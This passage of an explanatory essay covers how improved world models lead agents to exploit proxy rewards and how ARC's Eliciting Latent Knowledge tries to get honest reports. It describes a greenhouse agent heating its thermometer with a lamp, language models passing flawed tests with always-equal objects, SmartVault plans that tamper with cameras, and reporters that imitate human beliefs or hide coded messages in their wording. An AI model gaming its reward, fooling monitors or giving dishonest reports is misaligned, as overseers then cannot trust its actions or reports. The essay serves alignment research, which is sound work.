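Their agent can make every trade from the start, whereas an agent that plans with a learned model can only plan trades its model contains. When the greenhouse agent had one variable for all the air, it couldn't plan to save fuel by letting the seedlings get colder than the roof, because in its model the floor was always as warm as the roof. It could plan that trade once the variable was split.

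Finally, a new model may contain states unlike anything in the old one, so their value has to be extrapolated. Suppose growers' ratings of past greenhouse conditions rise steadily from 0.6 at 40% humidity to 0.9 at 70%, the dampest the greenhouse has ever been. A straight line through these ratings reaches 1.2 at 100%. The agent then learns that it can boil a tank of water to produce fog, which its old model had no variable for. If $\phi$ maps fog to "very humid air", fog scores higher than any other state the agent knows of. The growers would have rated it close to zero, because mould grows on wet leaves.

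### How this fits with Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A better world model affects each differently.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a plan that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the result depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the top-scoring options. A new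 model might therefore do little harm if it adds many plans with small errors, but a lot of harm if it adds a few with enormous ones.

The extremal variant occurs when very high scores arise only in unusual conditions, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The foggy greenhouse is one example. Manheim and Garrabrant give another, an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate.

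In the causal variant, the agent acts on the proxy without acting on the goal. In the greenhouse, the air warms the sensor, and the sensor determines the reading. Manheim and Garrabrant call using the lamp an intermediary intervention, because it acts on the sensor, in the middle of this chain. They would call editing the temperature log metric manipulation. They point out that causal failures don't require uncertainty or misunderstanding. An agent with a perfect model of the greenhouse would still use the lamp, so improving the model won't fix the problem.

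In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the normal cobra effect. A regulator sets up an incentive, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant in the situation the regulator had in mind. The greenhouse example fits closely, with the grower as the regulator and heat reaching the sensor from something other than the air as the overlooked cause. That heat was zero in every past record. The agent need not be hostile to the grower, but it does have to be capable enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warned in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that their results might not extend to models able to manipulate the proxy.

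### Was the proxy bad all along?

By one definition, the thermometer reward was always a bad one, and the new model only exposed the fact. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Using the lamp is better than using the heater when judged by the thermometer reading but worse when judged by the air temperature, whether or not the agent knows it. But Skalse and colleagues also say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the agent did keep the plants warm while it used its first model.

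Whether the grower could have chosen an unhackable proxy depends on which policies are available. If the greenhouse had no lamp or anything else that could warm the sensor separately, the thermometer reading would be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

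Such proxies become much rarer when the robot has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small adjustment to the probabilities of the agent's actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. For a finite list of policies, they prove that a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition they had overlooked, which rules out a special case where the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.)

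These theorems are less alarming than they sound, because they cover any reversal in the rankings, however small, and include policies that would do enormous good while scoring badly. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. The theorems show that bad reversals almost always exist, but whether an agent finds one depends on how hard it searches and what its model predicts.

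### The geometry of over-optimisation

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often over-optimisation occurs in small simulated worlds, and they also explain why it occurs. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and all the possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through this shape.

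An optimiser that starts inside the polytope moves in the direction of the proxy. As long as the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the optimiser hits a face and has to turn. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, both rewards are arrows of length 1, and the true reward points 40 degrees to the left of the proxy. The path hits a wall whose perpendicular points 20 degrees to the left of the proxy. Each unit of movement along the wall then adds about 0.34 to the proxy and subtracts about 0.34 from the true reward. If the two rewards were only 10 degrees apart, the same movement would add about 0.17 to the true reward. The true reward falls when the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular.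 Karwowski and colleagues show that this second angle shrinks as the path continues from one wall to the next, so the risk grows with optimisation pressure.

The shape of the polytope depends on what each action leads to, and an agent that plans with a world model uses the shape that model implies. In the first greenhouse model, the reading and the air temperature are the same variable, so the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction. However hard the agent optimises the proxy within that model, it also optimises the true reward. The better model adds dimensions in which the two directions differ, and the proxy is highest at a corner of the new polytope where the lamp is on and the heater is off. Karwowski and colleagues did not test a change of model. Their agents had correct, fixed models, and only the optimisation pressure changed.

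### When a change of model is harmless or helpful

Most improvements to a world model don't cause this problem. Suppose the greenhouse agent learns that air consists of nitrogen and oxygen molecules. Its old state "air at 20 degrees" now covers a vast number of molecular arrangements, but the plants do equally well in all of them. In general, if $V$ is constant within each old state and $U$ already matched those values, then $U \circ \phi$ equals $V$ and no plan has a gap.

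Approximate agreement is nearly as good. If the gap for every available plan lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the plan with the highest proxy score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the plan with the highest true value. The first plan's true value is at most $\varepsilon$ below its proxy score, and the second plan's true value is at most $\varepsilon$ above its own proxy score, which is no higher than the first plan's.

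Research on state abstraction, the grouping of similar states to make planning easier, has produced comparable guarantees. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds how much an agent loses when it finds the best policy for a simplified model and uses it in the full one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that groups states only if their rewards and transitions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Here the reward would have to be the true one, because a reward based on the thermometer would be the same for a warm greenhouse and a cold greenhouse with a warm sensor.

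A gap may also be harmless because no available plan exploits it. If the greenhouse has no lamp, the agent can learn everything about sensors and still run the heater. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy gives the others the same value that people do, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. They admit that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

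Sometimes the better model removes an error that was hurting both the proxy and the true objective. Suppose the first model ignored heat loss through the glass and predicted a 0.97 chance of success for closing the shutters with the heater off, when the real chance was 0.70. The agent would have chosen that plan. After learning about heat loss, it would run the heater as well, and both the proxy and the true result would rise from 0.70 to 0.95. Researchers usually mean this sort of case by "model exploitation", where a plan looks good only because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such errors are almost unavoidable when an agent has many policies to choose from, so correcting them could bring a large benefit.

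A finer model can also let the grower specify a better goal. While the model had only one "temperature" variable, nobody could tell the agent to care about the air rather than the sensor. With a separate variable for each, the grower can do this if somebody notices the split and can tell which variable is which.

### How to tell whether the model was responsible

An agent may over-optimise a proxy because it has searched harder, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. To show that a change in the agent's world model caused the over-optimisation, an experimenter would have to keep the proxy and the search effort the same and vary only the agent's representation or knowledge.

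This would be easy in the greenhouse. We could build two agents with the same reward and the same four plans, and have each score every plan once. One agent would have a single "temperature" variable, and the other would have separate variables for air and sensor. If only the second agent chooses the lamp, its extra knowledge is the cause. More computation wouldn't lead the first agent to the lamp, because its model gives the lamp 0.60 however many times it repeats the calculation. A third agent could have an equally large but irrelevant addition to its model, such as the colours of the pots, to check whether a bigger model changes behaviour for some other reason. A separate thermometer that the agents can't reach would measure the air.

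With trained neural networks this is much harder, because training changes knowledge and search together. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems, using a flawed set of tests as the reward. A program could pass these tests by cheating, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, but on a complete set of tests it peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

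At intervals during training, they also asked the model to assess a fixed set of solutions. Before cheating became frequent, the model got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting what the flawed tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. This order fits the idea that knowing about the difference leads to exploiting it. But the reward was also strengthening whatever behaviour scored well throughout training, so the order alone can't show that the knowledge caused the exploitation.

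However, a model can apparently begin to exploit a proxy before it distinguishes the proxy from the task. In one example from the study, the model was already using the always-equal object on a sorting problem by step 40 of training, and in its reasoning it treated this as a correct solution. It resembled the greenhouse agent that tries the lamp, sees the reading jump and concludes that the greenhouse is warm. By step 140, the model was writing that the trick didn't solve the problem.

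In the same study, Beigi and colleagues ran an intervention that comes closer to the test. They identified directions in the network's internal activity associated with the three abilities, and removed them. The model then cheated less but kept most of its programming ability. The intervention changes the representation without further training or changes to the tests. But one of the three abilities is reasoning about exploits, so removing the directions may have taken away a tendency to look for exploits as well as the knowledge that they exist.

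## How does Eliciting Latent Knowledge restate the problem?

The greenhouse agent's better model predicted that the air would often be too cold under the lamp, but the grower never heard about it. An honest answer to whether the plants would be warm would have let the grower reject the plan without knowing anything about lamps or sensors. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for ARC in December 2021, asks how to train a model to give such answers. Latent knowledge here means anything a model has inferred about the world that doesn't appear in its ordinary output.

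ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. De Blanc used a formula to look for a similar map, whereas ARC wants a neural network to learn its map from examples.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and devices for its owner to operate well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The main part of the system is the *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, and a second network learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast footage the second network rates highest.

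Some of these sequences will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, and another might feed a false picture to the camera. The footage would look perfect, so nothing would steer the search away from them. The camera has the same weakness as the greenhouse thermometer. But the tampering determines what the camera shows, so the predictor must represent it somewhere in its calculations to forecast the footage correctly.

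The owner could install more cameras, including cameras that watch one another. ARC thinks this is sensible but not enough. A sufficiently clever plan might still defeat them, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is already in a dangerous position. ARC would rather add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan even if nobody understands how it defeats the cameras.

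The reporter is hard to train because people can't supply correct answers about plans that fool them. The obvious approach is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does and notice any tampering. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. ARC finds it plausible, but not guaranteed, that the reporter will then be honest about plans that people couldn't follow. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods like this one, along with several others, and found that none did reliably well on the three challenges they set.

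### Two reporters with the same training score

To show what could go wrong, ARC assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which, and probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. If you fix some variables, such as the footage and the actions, you can calculate the probabilities for the rest.

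The people's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter could go through the points until it found the diamond, then look up which of the people's descriptions covers that point. ARC calls a reporter that fills in the people's variables this way the *direct translator*.

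The *human simulator* ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred. It uses only the footage and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion. The direct translator instead reports what a person should believe given the predictor's inferences.

An earlier post by Christiano, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes this down. Let $\omega$ be the footage, $s'$ a possible history of events in the AI's model, and $s$ a possible history in the person's. Let $P'$ and $P$ be the probabilities that the two models assign, and let $c$ be the correct map from the AI's histories to the person's. To a question $q$, the two reporters answer

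$$\text{direct translator: } \text{Answer}\big(q,\, c(P'(s' \mid \omega))\big) \qquad \text{human simulator: } \text{Answer}\big(q,\, P(s \mid \omega)\big).$$

Suppose both models include a history in which the diamond is really there and one in which someone has hacked the camera to show a diamond that isn't there. The map $c$ sends each history to its counterpart in the other model. The human simulator in effect sends both to the history with the real diamond, because both produce the same footage.

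In the training examples, people can see what is happening, so their beliefs are true. Both reporters get every answer right, and the data doesn't favour either. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator does better, because it copies their mistakes. ARC suggests ways to reduce this problem, such as penalising the reporter only when people are confident that its answer is wrong, or training an AI critic to point out how a confident label might be mistaken. Even if these methods removed every labelling error, both reporters would still fit the data equally well.

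The difference matters once the search uses the reporter's answers to choose plans. Suppose closing the steel shutters would keep the diamond safe with probability 0.90, and the footage would show it safe with the same probability. A second plan, which leaves a forgery on the pedestal, keeps the real diamond safe with probability only 0.10 but produces convincing footage with probability 0.99. Both reporters score the shutters at 0.90. The direct translator scores the forgery at 0.10, but a human simulator scores it at 0.99 if people believe what they see. An owner who rewards plans for getting a "yes" from the human simulator will therefore get the forgery, just as if the search had used the footage alone.

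ARC judges training methods by their worst case. Its researchers propose a method and then try to describe a possible predictor, however unlikely, for which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. That predictor can be a Bayes net, even though nobody expects a trained network to reason exactly like one. ARC sees no reason why a method that fails on such a tidy predictor should do better on a messy one.

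### Attempts to get better data

The two reporters score equally well in training because the labels contain only people's judgements about what they saw. *Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore looks for correct labels on questions that an ordinary observer would get wrong.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer looking for tampering thinks of three others, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator agrees with the operator.

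However, the observer would have understood the operator's plan if they had thought of flaw 9. A dishonest reporter could therefore simulate a more thorough observer, who has the same concepts but checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would miss a trick in training only if the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. The two reporters would therefore do equally well in training again. Their answers would differ later if the search found an attack that uses concepts people don't have. ARC imagines one that corrupts the camera's memory through an unfamiliar property of transistors. The simulated observer wouldn't find this attack, however thoroughly they checked for known flaws.

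AI could help people learn the missing concepts. Researchers have proposed training AI assistants through debate, or on tasks that can be split into pieces small enough for people to check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants teach people as much science as they can. A human operator could then use the transistor effect in a plan and label the result correctly.

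The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the SmartVault with no safeguards, since otherwise developers will be tempted to do without it. But explaining something may take far more computation than predicting it. ARC gives the example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicted the shape. If the assistants can't teach people everything the predictor has learned within the computation limit, a reporter can simulate the best-taught people, pass every training test, and still miss attacks that go beyond what those people learned.

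People could instead adopt the best available model directly. In a speculative method called *imitative generalisation*, a computer searches for the changes to people's Bayes net that would let them predict the footage best. The search can use the same kind of optimisation that trained the predictor, so people would no longer depend on science, which is slower. They would then use the improved net to operate the vault and answer questions.

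This works if the improved net adds variables for transistors and keeps the ones for diamonds and robbers. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it could forecast the footage very accurately without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. They would be like de Blanc's agent, which could predict the results of its actions but not score them. ARC adds that the familiar variables might stay in the net with new meanings, which would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed.

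ARC doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turned the output into video of ourselves. Working out the code's rules without help might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but with the simulation running, we might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. The right correspondence might be obvious once we had it. If people could say how they would recognise it, they might be able to train a reporter to find it. But ARC had no general account of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any given model. It also looked for *regularisers*, extra penalties in training that might favour the direct translator when the data don't.

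### Cells and gliders

ARC works through one example, the Game of Life, in enough detail to compare the two reporters as programs. The mathematician John Conway devised the game, which runs on a grid of cells. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor uses these rules to assign probabilities to possible histories of the grid.

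The people in this example see only the number of live cells in each area of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain the patterns in these numbers with a short list of objects. An A has size 4 and stays still, a B has size 3 and moves back and forth, and a D has size 5 and moves diagonally. When two objects collide, they become "Active", a state that grows and shrinks at random and emits a new D on 2% of steps.

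A D is a glider, a well-known pattern of five live cells. If you ask these people where a D that is at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at step 34, they answer (5, 11), because that is how Ds move. In the predictor's model, nothing moves and no rule refers to gliders. At each step two of the five cells die and two others come alive, and after four steps the original shape has formed again, one cell further along the diagonal.

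To answer questions about a D, the direct translator needs a stored copy of the five-cell pattern. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories $w$ in which this pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator works out the cell counts that people would see in each history, calculates how likely they would then think it that a D was there, and takes the average:

$$\text{direct} = \sum_{w:\ \text{pattern present}} P(w) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator} = \sum_{w} P(w)\, P_H(D \mid \text{counts in } w),$$

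where $P_H$ is the people's probability. Suppose the predictor gives probability 0.7 to a history with a glider and 0.3 to one where some unfamiliar arrangement of cells produces the same counts. If people who saw those counts would be 99% sure of a D, the direct translator answers 0.7 and the human simulator answers 0.99.

The direct translator needs a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, and the human simulator needs people's rules for how objects behave. The dictionary is short when a D has five cells. If a D had a million cells, its dictionary entry would have to specify all of them, while people could still use much the same rule about moving diagonally. ARC estimates that the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells and the rules grow more slowly, so with large enough objects the human simulator could be the simpler program. It could also be faster, because the direct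 translator has to check every cell in a pattern, whereas ARC assumes that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger. Training that selects for simple or fast programs might then produce the human simulator.

This comparison depends on the patterns having no short description. A million cells in a regular lattice would need only a brief entry. Christiano also says in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that he is "not very confident" that honest answering is more complex. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* raises the further concern that a predictor may already contain information about what people think, which could be easier to translate than the full state of the world. ARC later returned to the Game of Life and tried to identify gliders by searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output.

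### ARC's account of mismatch

ARC uses "ontology identification" for a special case of eliciting latent knowledge. The learned model works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. Other cases may be harder. For example, a predictor might train a smaller model while making a forecast, and some of its knowledge would then be in that inner model. In 2021, ARC was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

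*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes several ways in which the AI's variables might differ from ours. For example, they may be lower-level, as when people think about solid objects and the AI models atoms. ARC finds such cases useful as examples but doesn't expect them to be common. They might also be relatively easy to handle, because scientists could keep track of how the new structures make up the old ones.

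The AI's variables may also be higher-level. ARC imagines a system that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. It could still predict what a person would say, so if someone asked about that person's preferences, it might give that prediction instead of translating what its own model implies about those preferences.

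ARC worries most about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of ours and people might not recognise them as concepts. Researchers who looked inside large language models in 2021 found some computations they could recognise and many they couldn't. ARC thought these models might mostly use human concepts, but that they might also become harder to understand as they became more capable.

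De Blanc's problem concerns one agent whose ontology changes over time, whereas ARC's concerns a trained predictor and a person whose ontologies differ at one time. ARC calls this mostly a difference in framing. That seems right about the map itself, since both problems require a function from one set of variables to another. But changes over time add a practical difficulty. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, so training the predictor further could turn the translator's answers into nonsense, while a human simulator would go on giving plausible answers because it needs only the footage. ARC expects that developers may have to train the predictor in stages, on increasingly sophisticated plans. They would then have to update the reporter at each stage, and each update might produce a human simulator.

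### Would plain answers be enough?

ARC aims for *narrow elicitation*, which means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to someone who knew the facts. This doesn't require translating everything the predictor has learned. A reporter fails this test if it understands the question but gives a clearly wrong answer when the predictor has the information to answer correctly. Borderline cases, such as whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond, don't matter for this test.

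Suppose an AI thinks in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if nothing unusual has happened. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, the AI would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. Other questions have no clear answer. If people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu and the AI knows about viruses, ARC would not count a strange answer about miasma as a failure, because the human concept is too vague.

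The reporter must be able to distinguish the normal explanation for what people see from the alternatives. Footage that appears to show healthy people might do so, but it might also show a moving picture, human-shaped machines or actors. The reporter doesn't have to explain an unfamiliar technology. It can say that something happened for reasons people can't understand, as long as it doesn't say that the people in the footage are safe when they aren't.

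ARC thinks this could be enough for safety because people who are safe and free to reflect can settle the harder questions later. One way to use the answers is a chain of delegation, in which you use the reporter to compare the people you might be tomorrow and choose the one whose judgement you trust most. If one of them has missed a meal because of something the AI did, you would probably choose another. The person you choose then chooses in the same way, and so on for many steps. The AI acts on what it predicts the last person in the chain would want. It mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources they can use later, and doesn't need to know in detail what people in the distant future will value.

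This plan assumes that the AI can keep people safe while it pursues complicated projects, and that people are willing to wait for their future selves to decide. Small errors at each step could also add up. ARC replies that people already face this risk in ordinary life, because their choices today affect the kind of person who will choose tomorrow.

*Is ELK enough?* objects that even with a perfect translator, the owner may have to ask further questions before trusting a plan. In one example, the plan creates a "child AI" smarter than the predictor, so the predictor can't foresee exactly what it will do. The reporter might honestly say that the diamond will be safe, because the predictor believes it will be, and still be wrong. The owner would have needed to ask whether the plan created such an AI, and there may be other questions that nobody thinks to ask. Even if an AI can't deliberately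 exploit a trick it doesn't know about, a more sophisticated search might choose a plan for reasons the predictor hasn't represented, because the search in the SmartVault is separate from the predictor. Giving the reporter access to the search's internal state could reduce this problem.

Subtle manipulation is a more serious difficulty, which ARC itself raises. Narrow answers don't distinguish chance events from a clever plan that works in ways people can't understand. ARC imagines a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, after thinking it over, you decide to devote your time to making paperclips. The reporter can truthfully say that you have been fed and safe throughout, and you can't find anything wrong with how you reached your decision. But if the AI's goal is to do whatever your later self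 wants, the marketer has changed that goal.

ARC suggests comparing what happened with what could have happened. Before you saw the advertisement, you would have been equally willing to watch many others. If nearly all of those would have left you with no special interest in paperclips, your decision probably came from the particular one you saw. You can discover this without knowing how the advertisement worked. Christiano makes a similar argument in the earlier post about tiny machines that influence people's brains. He argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand, so an AI could look for a bias towards paperclips in people's decisions without explaining the machines.

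However, the comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose most atmospheres unlike our own would slowly drive people mad. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would then treat sanity as the unusual result. ARC would therefore give extra weight to the conditions people have adapted to, but someone then has to judge which new conditions are similar enough. The AI also has to work out what would have happened if other agents, including a hostile marketer, had acted differently. ARC acknowledges that eliciting latent knowledge may not provide this, so the case for relying on narrow answers depends partly on a method that ARC has only sketched.

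## Can training be made to favour the honest translator?

Correct labels can't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but the two reporters work differently inside, and training could penalise some feature of how the human simulator works. *Eliciting latent knowledge* explores penalties of this kind, which are its regularisers. Let $L(r)$ be the error of a reporter $r$ on the labelled questions and $R(r)$ its penalty. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest

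$$L(r) + \lambda R(r),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. Since $L$ is the same for both reporters, the one with the smaller penalty wins. ARC wanted an $R$ that would be smaller for the direct translator whatever the predictor was like. It considered five candidates and found a counterexample to each, though some of the counterexamples are much weaker than others.

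### Five penalties

ARC first considered penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary entry for each concept. Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few entries, but the simulator would still need the whole model. The Game of Life example is a counterexample, because the simulator becomes the simpler program once the predictor is large enough.

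The second candidate was computation time. The human simulator has to reason through the person's model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up may be slow in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables. Still, the simulator's work can also grow, because it imitates someone reasoning as well as possible, and some reasoning is extremely hard (ARC's extreme example is decrypting a message).

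The counterexample therefore assumes that the training questions never require very hard reasoning. Adding encrypted messages wouldn't necessarily help, because the predictor might be unable to decrypt them too, and then the translator would have no advantage. But ARC writes that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because someone might find a set of questions for which translating is the way to answer correctly that takes the least computation.

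Training could also penalise the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so a reporter that relies on the footage would incur a larger penalty. The penalty would have to cover the reporter's own computation too, or the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, because that determines whether people notice.

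But sometimes the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a robber might tamper with the camera first and then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Here it would stop early and report that the diamond is safe.

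Since a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor and a human simulator needs only the footage, ARC also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. But a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor, simulating a person when connected to that predictor, and giving nonsense answers with any other.

Memorising the predictor makes the reporter more complex, so a complexity penalty might discourage it, but not if the predictor has a short description. For example, a physics simulation can contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Such a predictor would be large enough to make the penalties on complexity and time ineffective, yet simple enough for the reporter to memorise. ARC still thought this penalty was promising for what it considered the typical case, where the reporter is much less complex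 than the predictor.

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across different inputs. Suppose two plans have almost the same actions and footage, but a person could notice the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a person. If training chose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter would have to handle an enormous number of them, and answering honestly might be the easiest way to pass.

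ARC's counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers would look consistent to a person. ARC suspects that some false answers would always look consistent, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. It argues that finding these answers depends mostly on the person's model, so the effort might not grow as the predictor does, though it calls the argument "very far from watertight".

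The counterexamples to the time and consistency penalties seem the weakest, because both assume that the dishonest reporter will continue to need little computation. The two penalties might reinforce each other, since keeping a false story consistent across many inputs takes time. ARC first expected the hard part to be finding any penalty that favoured the direct translator. It later thought that several of its ideas could handle the simplest version of the problem, and no longer saw a clear fundamental obstacle. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

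### What the ELK prize added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main groups of winning proposals. Most proposals explored ideas ARC had also considered.

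One group of proposals relies on the fact that only the direct translator can give different answers about two situations with identical footage. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose people who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number from 1 to 10, answers "no" if it gets a 10, and answers "yes" otherwise. Its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to where the diamond is. Scrambling adds little complexity or computation, so if the human simulator was much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is too.

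The largest group of prize-winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little, because the second AI would find them too hard to unscramble. But the reporter could hide a code in its wording, so that "the diamond is safe" carried one message and "the diamond is secure" another. Restricting the answers to a few words and requiring them to be consistent would make this harder. ARC replies that the reporter could still encode information by choosing among the many stories that fit the footage. If tampering is possible, the reporter could also encode information in whether it says any took place.

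Another prize-winning proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber hides each theft behind a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. Raising the screen takes 1 second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft it takes about 0.002 seconds, too fast for the camera to record. The direct translator reports all ten thefts, while the human simulator suddenly changes its answer at the tenth. To use this difference, training would need a measure of how similar two situations are, such as the distance between the predictor's internal states. ARC points out that this measure could mislead. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would be a small change to its state but a large change in what it represents.

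The proposal closest to ontology shift was to train a series of gradually more complex predictors, with a reporter for each. Direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about the first predictor. Each later reporter might then need only a small update to keep translating directly, which could be easier than switching to human simulation.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor that models gliders might begin to model cells as well and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell-based forecast has little weight at first, the reporter needs a whole new set of rules to translate it. If simulating a person is simpler than learning those rules, the training update may add a simulator to the reporter instead. The reporter would then translate the predictor's model of gliders but imitate a person's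 answers for everything else.

### A theorem about training on behaviour

Many of these proposals use information from inside the predictor or the reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers what developers can guarantee if they can only reward behaviour. It represents training with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with added variables for the agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides. In one example, an agent answers questions about weather reports that don't record sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements in the reports, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements. But it has no arrow from sunshine to the utility, because the developers can't reward an answer for matching something they don't observe.

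The paper calls an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when the linesman makes a mistake. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a reasonable way to get honest ones.

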